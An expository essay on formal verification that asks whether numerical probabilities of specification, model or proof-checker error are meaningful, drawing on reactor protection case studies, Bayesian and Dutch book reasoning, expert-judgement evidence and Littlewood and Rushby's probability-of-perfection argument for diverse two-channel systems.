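# Whether numerical probabilities of proof, specification or model error are meaningful

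## What can still be wrong after a system has been proved correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software tools, that a system meets its specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. Engineers have applied it to operating system kernels, cryptographic protocols and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. Its advantage over testing is that a proof covers every input within the scope of the specification, not just the ones somebody thought to try.

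A proof of correctness shows only that a system meets one specification within one mathematical model. People make mistakes when they write specifications, build models and program the tools that check proofs. Residual doubt is the doubt about a system's safety that remains after the proof and all other checks have succeeded. Some engineers and AI researchers express it as a probability. Others hold that such numbers have no adequate basis, and prefer to list the reasons for doubt and remove them, or to state their confidence in words.

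### A reactor shutdown program

A reactor trip system shuts down a nuclear reactor when instrument readings leave the safe range. The software company Galois built a demonstration trip system, *HARDENS*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and presented it to the NRC in October 2022. Trip systems are good candidates for proof because their logic is simple.

Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that the English requirement reads "shut down if the pressure gets too high" and that the reactor has four pressure channels. An engineer has to make this exact. Write r₁ to r₄ for the four readings, L for the limit and P for the program. One possible specification is:

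*For all r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄: if at least two of the readings exceed L, then P(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) = trip.*

A proof tool derives this formula from the mathematical definition of P by fixed rules of logic, for every combination of readings. But the formula is only about four numbers and a function. To conclude anything about the reactor, the engineer must also assume that the readings follow the real pressure, that the chip executes P as the model describes, and that the breakers open when the trip signal arrives. Some of these assumptions belong to the world model, the mathematical description of the system's surroundings on which a proof relies. Nobody writes down the others. The engineer can therefore conclude only that the real program meets the specification if the assumptions are true and the model matches the real program.

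In HARDENS the chain is longer. It starts with the NRC's request for proposals, written in English, which engineers turned into formal requirements. Automatic solvers checked that the requirements were consistent, complete and possible to satisfy. The engineers then restated the requirements as theorems about an executable model of the whole system, written in a specification language called Cryptol. Tools used that model to generate C code and circuit designs for a handful of critical components. Engineers wrote other versions by hand, and two verification tools compared the versions with the model and with each other. Another tool checked the processor design against the specification of its instruction set. The chain starts with an English document and ends with a physical chip, and no proof covers either because neither is a mathematical object.

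Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal specification, wrote long ago that whether a specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument" (quoted in Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*).

### Where error can remain

John Rushby, who helped develop the proof tool PVS, lists hazards to a formal proof in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). The first is that the engineers may have asked for the wrong thing. If the reactor must also shut down when its coolant stops flowing, but nobody wrote that requirement, the program can meet its specification while the core overheats. Rushby thought wrong requirements were the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

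A program is correct if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it does no unacceptable harm where people use it, so neither property guarantees the other. Rushby (2007) observed in *What Use is Verified Software?* that systems built on correct programs can fail because the verified properties were inadequate, and that satisfactory systems can contain incorrect programs because the rest of the system shields them from the circumstances that would expose their faults. Engineers look for missing requirements through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, but no method guarantees that they will find every missing requirement. Birla, Carte and colleagues (2024), writing as NRC staff in *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, report that traditional techniques have missed hazards. They add that even STPA, a newer technique the industry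 considers promising, cannot by itself assure completeness, and that its results depend strongly on the analyst's competence.

Even if the requirements are right, engineers may formalise them badly, for instance by writing assumptions that contradict each other. They might assume both that a channel always reports less than 100 and that it sometimes reports 150. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the tool can prove both that the reactor is safe and that it is not. Engineers can rule out a contradiction by finding a mathematical structure in which all the assumptions are true.

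A specification can also be consistent but wrong. If three channels are broken and broken channels report zero, at most one reading can exceed L, so a program that does nothing while the pressure climbs still satisfies the formula above. The engineers may have intended a broken channel to count as a vote for shutdown. No proof tool can detect the omission, because the formula is its only record of what they intended.

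Mistakes in specifications are common. Rushby cites an exercise in which researchers ran mechanical analysis on specifications written in the Z notation, some of them of industrial significance, and found flaws in most. Careful review helps but does not catch every error. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 43 software repositories with 2,705 formal specifications, and human curators approved every stage of the work. The agents could also submit machine-checked proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the manual review had missed. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents build verified checking programs, reviewers found defects in specifications, including some in the published standards.

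Rushby advises challenging a specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it, looking for counterexamples to things that ought not, and running it where the notation allows. He adds that a flawed specification does not always invalidate the theorem, since the proof may never use the flawed part. Others found flaws in several of his own specifications, but none of them invalidated the theorem he had claimed.

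A further group of errors lies between the verified model and the running code. Two tools used on one project may interpret the same text differently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that reviewers found a spurious proof that arose this way between two trusted components. Parts of the system may also have no proof. In *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, Bloomfield (2024) listed several areas of doubt about HARDENS, including whether some links between notations were proved or merely transcribed, the specification of hand-written code such as the user interface, and the link from the formal requirements back to the NRC's original request. He allowed that some of these doubts might reflect his team's misunderstanding and others the limited scope of the demonstration.

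Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate work across many computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs were in the specifications, in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the outside world, and in auxiliary tools. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols themselves.

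The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* concerns a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof tool. The blogger had another AI agent attack the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory error in the program's own code. It did find a way to crash the unverified module that reads archive files, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

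Engineers can now close much of the gap between model and code, at least for small systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, down to the bytes of its compiled image. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, the proof has about 1.6 million lines, and the work took 102 days. A proof at that level doesn't depend on the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, being correct. It does depend on a formal model of the processor, and the researchers found a bug in that model as well as 11 in the kernel.

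The processor model is one assumption about the surroundings, and such assumptions can be false even when every line of code is right. In the shutdown program, the specification assumes that the channels report the real pressure. If a shared fault makes all four read low, the theorem still holds but the reactor is in danger. Rushby therefore wanted even fully verified software to be tested thoroughly, because tests on the real platform probe the assumptions behind the proof.

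Last, the proof tool may be unsound, meaning that it accepts a proof of something false. Many tools limit this risk by passing every proof through a kernel, a small core program (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) that checks each step. Rushby mentions the kernel of the tool HOL Light, which has about 400 lines and has been proved sound using a strengthened version of HOL Light. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), on a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, describes soundness bugs in a kernel as "rare but not entirely non-existent". Larger tools have more room for such bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts how fuzzing exposed several soundness bugs in commercial equivalence checkers, which hardware companies trust enough to rely on when signing off a design.

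### Which errors matter most

Rushby left wrong requirements out of his ranking of the hazards because they threaten unverified software just as much, and because an error in them calls the whole system into question. He also left out contradictions, since engineers can eliminate them. He ranked incorrect formalisation first among the rest, incompleteness and gaps second, and an unsound tool last.

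He based the top place on personal experience that even a sound and complete verification "may not mean what we think it means". He based the bottom place on the fact that, although all the major verification systems had contained flaws, to his knowledge no false claim from them had been used in a wider context.

The design of a later system gives the ranking some support. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes building two checkers for each proof format and using different kernels and solvers to check the proofs about them, so that one tool's mistake would probably show up as a disagreement. The paper notes that specifications and reviews lack this protection, because the same misunderstanding can pass through both versions.

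The evidence for ranking checker bugs last looks weaker than it did in 2009. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account, in which Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, on July 25, 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of that report. Nobody had built anything on the false theorem, so Rushby's remark just about stands. But the release notes in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe how a false proof could get past two checkers by exploiting both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in an independent checker. Rushby's experience came from people who wanted their theorems to be true. A flaw that an honest user would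 rarely meet is a bigger concern when a person or program is searching for anything the checker will accept.

### All-or-nothing proofs and probabilistic targets

A system fails when it does not do what people need it to do, whether or not it meets its specification. For a system that acts only when needed, such as a reactor trip system, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. Rushby gives the example of a claim that a nuclear plant's primary protection system has a pfd below 10⁻³, or fewer than one failure per thousand demands on average.

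It may seem odd to speak of chance here, since software does not wear out. A faulty program fails every time the circumstances that activate the fault arise. The chance lies in the circumstances. If F is the set of demands on which the program fails, and p(x) is the probability that a given demand is x, then

pfd = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F.

The shutdown program ignores broken channels. If one demand in 5,000 arrives when three channels are broken, that fault contributes 1/5,000, or 0.0002, to the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

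This example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as which demand arrives next and how many channels are broken when it does. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, such as not knowing whether the program contains the fault, and more evidence could reduce it. Rushby illustrates the difference with a coin, which can be tossed many times to find out whether it is fair, although the next toss is unpredictable even if it is.

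A proof bears on the epistemic question, but its result is all-or-nothing. If all its premises are true, the program never violates the specification, and the corresponding probability of violation is zero. If a premise is false, the proof gives no upper limit on the pfd, which could be anywhere from tiny to close to 1. Targets for whole systems are set as probabilities or rates because they must also allow for parts that break at random, such as a pfd of 10⁻³, or about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for an airliner. An assessor therefore can't match a proof directly to such a target. Rushby connects the two by leaving the claim absolute and attaching the uncertainty to the evidence. An assessor may then be 99.9% confident that a program has no runtime errors, or 95% confident, after testing, that its pfd is below 10⁻³. In the second statement, the 10⁻³ is aleatory and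 the 95% is epistemic.

Such judgments are usually made in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. A proof is one item of that evidence. Birla and colleagues report that when researchers arranged the HARDENS material in this form, they found gaps, mostly in the supporting evidence. The amount of doubt that remains matters in practice because nuclear plants guard against it with diverse backups, systems that do the same job by different means. According to the abstract of *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, the NRC's longer-term question is whether strong enough assurance could make those diverse backups unnecessary.

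Rushby wants the assessor to estimate the probability of such errors. In 2009 he proposed orders of magnitude for each of the hazards he had ranked, although earlier in the same paper he had written that he could not suggest their specific contributions. The argument for giving a number is that somebody has to decide about the backup anyway, and others can challenge a stated probability and compare it with the target. Opponents say the number lacks adequate grounds. Sixteen bugs in three systems, or one hole in a kernel, show that such errors happen, but not how likely the next proof is to contain one, and a figure drawn from an expert's experience can look like a measurement once it is used in a calculation.

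## What a probability of error could mean

Rushby suggested that, after enough careful challenges, an assessor could put the probability of error in the formal statements behind a proof at around 10⁻⁴. Suppose an assessor of the reactor shutdown program agrees and writes, "The probability that this specification is wrong is 1 in 10,000." Here "wrong" means the specification allows some dangerous behaviour that the people who wanted the program would have ruled out.

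There is only one specification, and it is either right or wrong, so its probability of error differs from a pfd, which describes many demands, even though the sentence is worded like a statement of one. The assessor might be talking about how often specifications are wrong, about the process that produced this one, or about their own confidence.

### Frequency, process or belief

A frequency is the proportion of cases in which something happens. The shutdown formula leaves out broken channels no matter how many times someone examines it, so the frequency of error for this specification alone is 0 or 1. To get 1 in 10,000, the assessor has to include other specifications, and the sentence is then true if one in 10,000 of that group is wrong. Nobody has counted errors across tens of thousands of comparable specifications, and the result would depend heavily on which ones count as comparable.

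Rushby and the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood offer a way to speak of chance when there is only one system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat a program as a random selection from the set of all programs. The problem and the methods of development and checking determine how likely each program is to be selected. The same idea works for specifications. Let π(s) be the chance that the process produces specification s, and let w(s) be 1 if s is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

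probability of error = Σ π(s) w(s), summed over every specification s the process could produce.

The assessor's sentence is true on this reading if the sum is 0.0001. Littlewood and Rushby use the sum as the probability that a program is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They don't equate perfection with having a valid proof, because the specification may be flawed. They treat a proof as evidence that should influence an assessor's beliefs about imperfection.

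A project normally runs its process once, so nobody observes π. A team that has AI agents write its specifications could rerun the process thousands of times, but somebody would still have to judge which results were wrong, and a judge who shared the agents' misunderstanding would accept the wrong ones. The error rate may also depend on how the process is described. Rushby imagines all the software that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same design problem. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* uses subsystems of a given size and kind of function, developed by given methods. That wider group includes other design problems, some of them easier, so its error rate may be different. Even a correct figure for the process would not establish whether a particular specification is correct, because a specification that ignores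 broken channels is wrong however rarely the process makes such mistakes.

Most assessors who give such numbers are stating a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses a person's degree of belief. Littlewood and Rushby say that the values they suggest for assessors represent beliefs about the world and have no "in-the-world meaning" of their own. These may be beliefs about the process that produces specifications. An assessor who thinks this process is equally likely to have an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 should give a probability of about 0.0005, the average of the two rates, that a particular specification is wrong.

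If an assessor who states a probability of error is reporting a degree of belief, the statement is true whenever the assessor really is that confident, even if the specification is terrible. A second assessor who states a different probability does not contradict the first, since each is reporting their own state of mind. It is also unclear whether people have beliefs this exact. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, interpret probabilities as degrees of belief but acknowledge the objection that asking experts for a full probability distribution assumes they have one to report.

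### The betting argument

The philosophers Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to bets. This gives the numbers a use and supports an argument that they should obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no probability is negative, a tautology (a statement true by its logical form) has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible things is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The argument is called the Dutch book argument, after the term for a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. It can be laid out as four premises.

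1. If your degree of belief in a claim is q, you should regard q × S as a fair price, for buyer and seller alike, for a bet that pays S if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.
2. If you regard each of several bets as fair, you should regard them as fair when taken together.
3. If your prices break the axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which you lose money whatever happens.
4. It is irrational to have degrees of belief that expose you to such a loss.

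Suppose the assessor is 97% confident that the specification is right and 5% confident that it is wrong. By the first premise, $97 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the specification is right, and $5 is a fair price for one that pays $100 if it is wrong. An assessor who buys both pays $102 and gets back $100 either way.

The third premise is a theorem. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved its converse in 1955. With suitable limits on the bets, nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms. The other premises are open to dispute. The first already contains part of the conclusion. Selling a $100 bet on "wrong" for $5 has the same results as buying a $100 bet on "right" for $95, so anyone who accepts $5 as a fair price for both buying and selling has already agreed that the two probabilities add up to 1. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*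 (2013) calls the second premise the Package Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a counterexample to it in which a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

Critics of the fourth premise point out that people can decline to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would hand the assessor a certain gain. The encyclopedia also notes that the loss is certain only if the parties place the bets and settle them. A bet on the shutdown specification may never be settled, because an accident or a careful reviewer may show that the specification is wrong, but no event will ever show that it is right. Suppose an assessor is 5% confident that it is wrong and expects half of such errors to come to light before the plant closes. If the bet pays $100 only when somebody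 finds an error, a fair price is $2.50, because the bet is on the specification being wrong *and* somebody finding out. If the seller refunds the price whenever nobody finds an error, the buyer can't lose and even $99 would be a good price, so neither price reveals the assessor's 5%.

A defender of the argument can ask the assessor to imagine an infallible judge who settles every bet. Nobody would then lose real money, but many philosophers think the argument doesn't depend on real losses. On this view, a Dutch book exposes an inconsistency, because the assessor rates each bet as fair although the bets together are certain to lose. According to the encyclopedia, the argument can establish this kind of defect, given idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide the evaluation of bets. Read this way, the argument applies even to bets that nobody will ever settle, but only as a check on whether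 an assessor's numbers are consistent with each other. An assessor who gives 5% to "wrong" and 95% to "right" passes this check, and so does one who gives 0.01% and 99.99%.

### Doubt about a theorem

The probability axioms allow any degree of doubt about whether a specification captures what people need from a shutdown program, because what they need is a fact about the world. Doubt about a proof is harder to reconcile with the axioms. Many versions of them give probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to recognise. If the shutdown program meets its formula, that follows logically from the program's mathematical definition. An assessor who obeyed these axioms would therefore have to be certain of it before anyone had tried to prove it, and the proof tool's success could not make them more confident.

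Some versions require certainty only about the tautologies of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Even this is hard to satisfy, because checking whether two circuits without memory always give the same output means deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology, and the formula can be so large that hardware companies need commercial equivalence checkers.

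It seems wrong to call someone irrational for doubting a theorem they have not seen proved. The Stanford encyclopedia describes someone who is not certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they don't know that anyone has proved it. A bookmaker could inflict a sure loss on this person only by knowing something about mathematics that the person does not.

Ian Hacking built on this thought in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. Someone may know that A is true and that A implies B without having put the two together, and for that person it remains possible that B is false. A sure loss counts against people only if they could recognise it from what they know. An assessor may therefore give a theorem probability 0.9 and move to 1 on working through a proof. But the rules then exclude very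 little, so until someone finds a connection between the theorem and what the assessor knows, 0.3 is as permissible as 0.9.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that sets prices each day for bets on mathematical statements while a separate process gradually proves theorems. The requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement and that its prices obey the probability axioms in the limit. The prices can also become sensible long before any proof arrives. For example, if some very distant digits of π show no pattern that an efficient method could exploit, the price of a bet that such a digit is 7 approaches 1 in 10.

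This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that probabilities for mathematical statements make no sense, but it is little help to an assessor who has to judge one theorem by a deadline. The guarantees concern the long run and include no date by which the probability assigned to a given theorem becomes reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on a real verification project.

In practice an assessor relies on a checker, which adds a different kind of doubt. Whether the theorem follows from its assumptions is a mathematical question, and so is whether the checker's code, run exactly as written, would accept only valid proofs. But whether a particular computer ran that code correctly on a particular occasion, on the right file and without a memory fault, is a question about a physical event. Ordinary probability applies to such events without difficulty, and engineers can estimate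 the answer from hardware failure rates.

These doubts also have different remedies. Running the same checker on a second computer reduces doubt about whether the first computer ran it correctly. It would not have caught the Lean kernel bug of July 2026, because every working computer would have accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A second checker with different code can catch such a bug, unless both checkers share the mistake or one false proof can exploit a different bug in each. Rushby's figure of 10⁻⁵ or smaller for the whole verification system combines all these doubts in one number.

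An assessor can also avoid the restriction imposed by the axioms by describing the theorem differently. "The next theorem that this tool accepts will be false" is a claim about future events, so it can have any probability. But that probability describes the tool and the people using it, just as the chance of a wrong specification described the process. It doesn't take into account anything the assessor learns by reading the theorem.

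### Four tests of a meaningful number

Coherence is therefore too weak a standard for the assessor's 1 in 10,000. Four further tests ask more of it.

1. Something would count as the number's being wrong.
2. Evidence moves the number in a determinate way.
3. Competent assessors with the same evidence come close to each other.
4. Decisions improve when people use the number.

If a specification said to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong turns out to be faulty, the estimate could still have been sound. A set of such estimates is easier to refute. If an assessor gives the same estimate for 100 unrelated specifications, the chance that any of them is wrong should be about 1%, so a single error would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Finding no errors would be much weaker evidence that the estimates were right, because even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, all 100 specifications would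 be correct about 90% of the time. Undetected errors would also be counted as successes, so the record is only as reliable as the search for errors.

For evidence, the usual rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the new probability of a claim from its old probability and from how well the claim predicted the evidence. Suppose the assessor starts at 1 in 100. A reviewer who would catch 90% of wrong specifications, and who never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The new probability is

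(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.001.

If the probability of an error remaining after the first review is about 1 in 1,000, a second review that finds nothing lowers it to about 1 in 10,000, provided the second reviewer would catch 90% of the errors the first one missed. But if both reviewers learned the same mistaken view of the requirements, the second might catch only 20% of those errors, and the probability would fall only to about 8 in 10,000. Bayes' theorem gives a definite answer only when the assessor has grounds for the starting probability and the catch rates, and such grounds are hard to find.

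Agreement between assessors matters because if one puts the probability of error at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, at least one of them is badly wrong. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because people with the same training can make the same mistake.

Whether an estimated probability of error improves a decision depends on the decision. If a plant can do without its diverse backup whenever the probability is below 1 in 1,000, a rough estimate will do, because 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 lead to the same choice. The fair comparison is with what the plant would have done without the estimate, which might be to keep the backup in every case.

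### How well experts agree, and how often they are right

Engineers are still developing methods that need numerical probabilities of error. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a new way to calculate probabilistic confidence in an assurance case. There is little evidence on whether people can estimate these probabilities well, especially for software.

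Bloomfield and colleagues ran one of the few direct experiments. They gave 12 experts from several European countries a 20-minute presentation on a safety-critical system and asked them to judge the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one of its safety functions. The experts judged it again after individually requesting further information, again after everyone had seen all of that information, and a last time after discussing their decisions. All were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had developed and assessed them for many years.

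Three of the 12 doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the function met safety integrity level 2, which requires a pfd below 10⁻². Yet their beliefs implied an overall pfd of 0.01, right at that limit, because even a small chance of a much higher pfd can raise the average substantially. For instance, a 90% chance that the pfd is 0.003 and a 10% chance that it is 0.07 give an average of about 0.01.

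The researchers mainly wanted to know whether experts' beliefs are lopsided in this way, and the result makes that plausible. It also gives some evidence about how far experts agree, since a quarter of them differed greatly from the rest. It doesn't show how accurate they were, because there was no known failure rate to compare with their answers. The experts were also judging a pfd, which testing can at least estimate, and were not asked how likely a specification or a proof was to be wrong.

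Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed the wider evidence on expert judgements of safety risk. They distinguish accuracy, which is closeness to the true value, from calibration. A well-calibrated expert who gives many ranges with 90% confidence captures the true value 90% of the time. Rowe and Wright had earlier reviewed eight studies that compared experts with lay people, none of which showed whether the experts' risk estimates were accurate. The experts did not agree well with each other, which Rae and Alexander take as a strong sign that their estimates were not accurate. In another study, insurance underwriters estimated death rates in the general population, a subject they dealt with at work, and did only slightly better than lay people. Rae and Alexander conclude that even this advantage disappears when the answer is unknown at the time of the estimate.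 Experts then tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

Part of the explanation is a lack of feedback. People learn to estimate well by finding out how their estimates turned out, and for very low failure rates they almost never find out. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert's probability in such cases is in practice an endorsement of the design and the methods used to make it safe, even though it looks like an estimate of the remaining risk.

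The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which events tested the numbers. Rae and Alexander quote the physicist Richard Feynman's complaint that "engineering judgement" at NASA meant making up numbers. In his appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the shuttle Challenger, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. One of the 110 flights after Challenger, Columbia's in 2003, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If each flight carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one loss was about 67% on the engineers' figure and about 0.1% on the managers'. The managers' figure was meaningful because events could show that it was badly wrong, but this took more than a hundred flights. A specification that a plant uses only once has no such series of trials.

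Combining several experts' estimates helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the experiments that Rae and Alexander cite, combined forecasts were better than typical individual ones and often better than the best. But averaging does not remove an error that all the experts share, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. The method of combining also matters a great deal when the estimates are far apart. If nine experts say 0.001 and three say 0.1, the median is 0.001 but the mean is about 0.026.

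Another approach is to test the experts first. In Roger Cooke's Classical Method, experts answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who do better get more weight on the question of real interest. Cooke holds that good calibration on the test questions carries over to that question. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe reply that the test may mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject can outrank someone who knows it well. The dispute was still unsettled twenty-five years after Cooke introduced the method. It is hard to see how it could be settled for probabilities of 1 in 10,000, because checking whether the skill carries over would take tens of thousands of cases.

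## The probability that software is perfect

Even a rough probability of imperfection is useful if engineers can multiply it by another small number, because the product may be a failure probability far lower than anyone could establish by testing. This is the best technical argument for giving such numbers. Littlewood and Rushby worked it out for systems in which a complex program has a simple backup.

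Software that is perfect in this sense will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, though its hardware can still break. The shutdown program that ignores broken channels is correct but imperfect, and a perfect program might be incorrect because it violates a minor requirement about log file format. Reliability depends on how often a program fails, so a program that fails on one demand in a million is very reliable but not perfect.

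Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, remarked that someone might believe that a system never fails and yet reject a claim that it fails with probability 10⁻⁹ per hour, even though never failing is the stronger claim. Simplicity and proof can support a claim that a program has no faults. If the program is conceded to have faults, showing that they almost never cause failures would take an impractical amount of testing.

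A probability of imperfection also applies to a system's whole life. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the chance of a program running without failure for any given period is at least the chance that it is perfect. If the probability of imperfection is 10⁻⁴, the program has at least a 99.99% chance of never failing, however many demands it receives. By contrast, a program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has only about a 37% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failure.

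### Sizewell B's two protection systems

The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

The primary and secondary systems together were required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷. Assessors could justify 10⁻³ for the primary system and regarded 10⁻⁴ as a very conservative figure for the secondary one. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁷. Nobody could assume that the systems would fail independently, but as Littlewood reconstructs the argument, the pessimism about the secondary system was supposed to make up for that. He objected that pessimism about one system is very different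 from dependence between the failures of both. Nobody can tell whether there is enough pessimism without knowing how strongly the failures are connected.

Failures tend to be connected because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in ten is hard, each channel has a 1% chance of failing on a hard demand, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.001, and multiplying gives one in a million. But both channels fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times higher. In general, for two ordinary channels,

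pfd of the system = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here θA and θB are the chances that programs developed like A and B fail on a given demand, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two tend to be high on the same demands. In the example it is 9 × 10⁻⁶. Littlewood and Rushby say that assessors typically do not know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it. Experiments have repeatedly shown that it is not safe to assume separately developed programs fail independently.

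### Multiplying failure by imperfection

Littlewood's way out was to ask a different question about the simple channel. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let pB be the probability that the process that produced B yields an imperfect channel. Assume for now that both numbers are known. When a demand arrives, there are four cases:

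- A works and B is perfect, so the reactor shuts down.
- A works and B is imperfect, so A shuts the reactor down.
- A fails and B is perfect, so B shuts the reactor down.
- A fails and B is imperfect, so the system may fail.

Only the last case is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about it, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
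= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= pA × pB.

The last line holds only if learning that B is imperfect leaves the probability that A fails unchanged. In the example with hard demands, learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing about the demand, because B has the same faults whichever demand arrives. Learning that B has failed, however, would reveal that the demand is hard and raise the chance that A fails from 0.001 to 0.01. Zhao and colleagues picture one urn of possible demands and another of programs that B's developers might have written. A draw from one doesn't influence a draw from the other.

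In 2000 Littlewood only assumed this independence, calling it more plausible than independence between the failures of two channels. The 2012 paper derives it, provided pA and pB are known. If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁷. These are the Sizewell numbers, but 10⁻⁴ is now the chance that the secondary system has any critical design fault, and the two numbers can validly be multiplied.

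The assumption about an imperfect B is very pessimistic. If B's faults showed up on only one in 100 of the demands that defeat A, the true risk would be 100 times smaller than the bound. Overestimating risk is the safer error in a safety argument, and the assumption means the assessor does not need to know how B would fail. The derivation also requires that either channel can make the system safe without the other, and that the two share very little machinery.

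### Why a valid proof is not enough

The derivation fails at the third case if pB is defined as the probability that the proof about B is flawed, although people who check proofs know more about that probability. If A fails and B has a valid proof, the system is safe only if the proof guarantees that B works on that demand.

The shutdown formula, which omits broken sensor channels, shows why it may not. If A's developers worked from the same formula, A and B both do nothing on the one demand in 5,000 where the omission matters, even though the proof about B has no flaw. The system's pfd is then at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, 2,000 times the Sizewell target.

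Littlewood and Rushby therefore need a property that guarantees the software will not fail on any demand, that stays the same from one demand to the next, and whose uncertainty is aleatory. A valid proof does not qualify, because the specification may still be wrong, and more evidence could settle whether it is. Using pB does not remove this doubt, because whoever assigns pB has to account for it.

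Even then, some doubts do not fit into pB. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, monitoring software on an Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, so it classed real readings as a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. In Littlewood and Rushby's view the monitor did not fail, because it checked exactly what its designers had specified. They argue that perfection is the wrong notion for the match between a sensor reading and the event it is supposed to reveal, since the match may be good on one occasion and bad on another. An assessor has to treat that match as a matter of reliability. A claim that a monitor is perfect therefore covers only how it checks a property, and the property may still be a poor sign of danger.

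The same incident shows that a second channel adds its own risk, because it can act when it should not. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is usually just expensive, but a false alarm in a system like the A300's can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that risk separately.

### Doubts that both channels share

An assessor can only have beliefs about the values of pA and pB, and those beliefs may be connected even though the events are not. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less confident in B as well.

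Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the problem well or badly. If they understood it well, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001; if badly, pA is 0.0019 and pB is 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is 10⁻⁵. But the correct bound is the average of the two possible products, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so multiplying the averages understates it by almost half.

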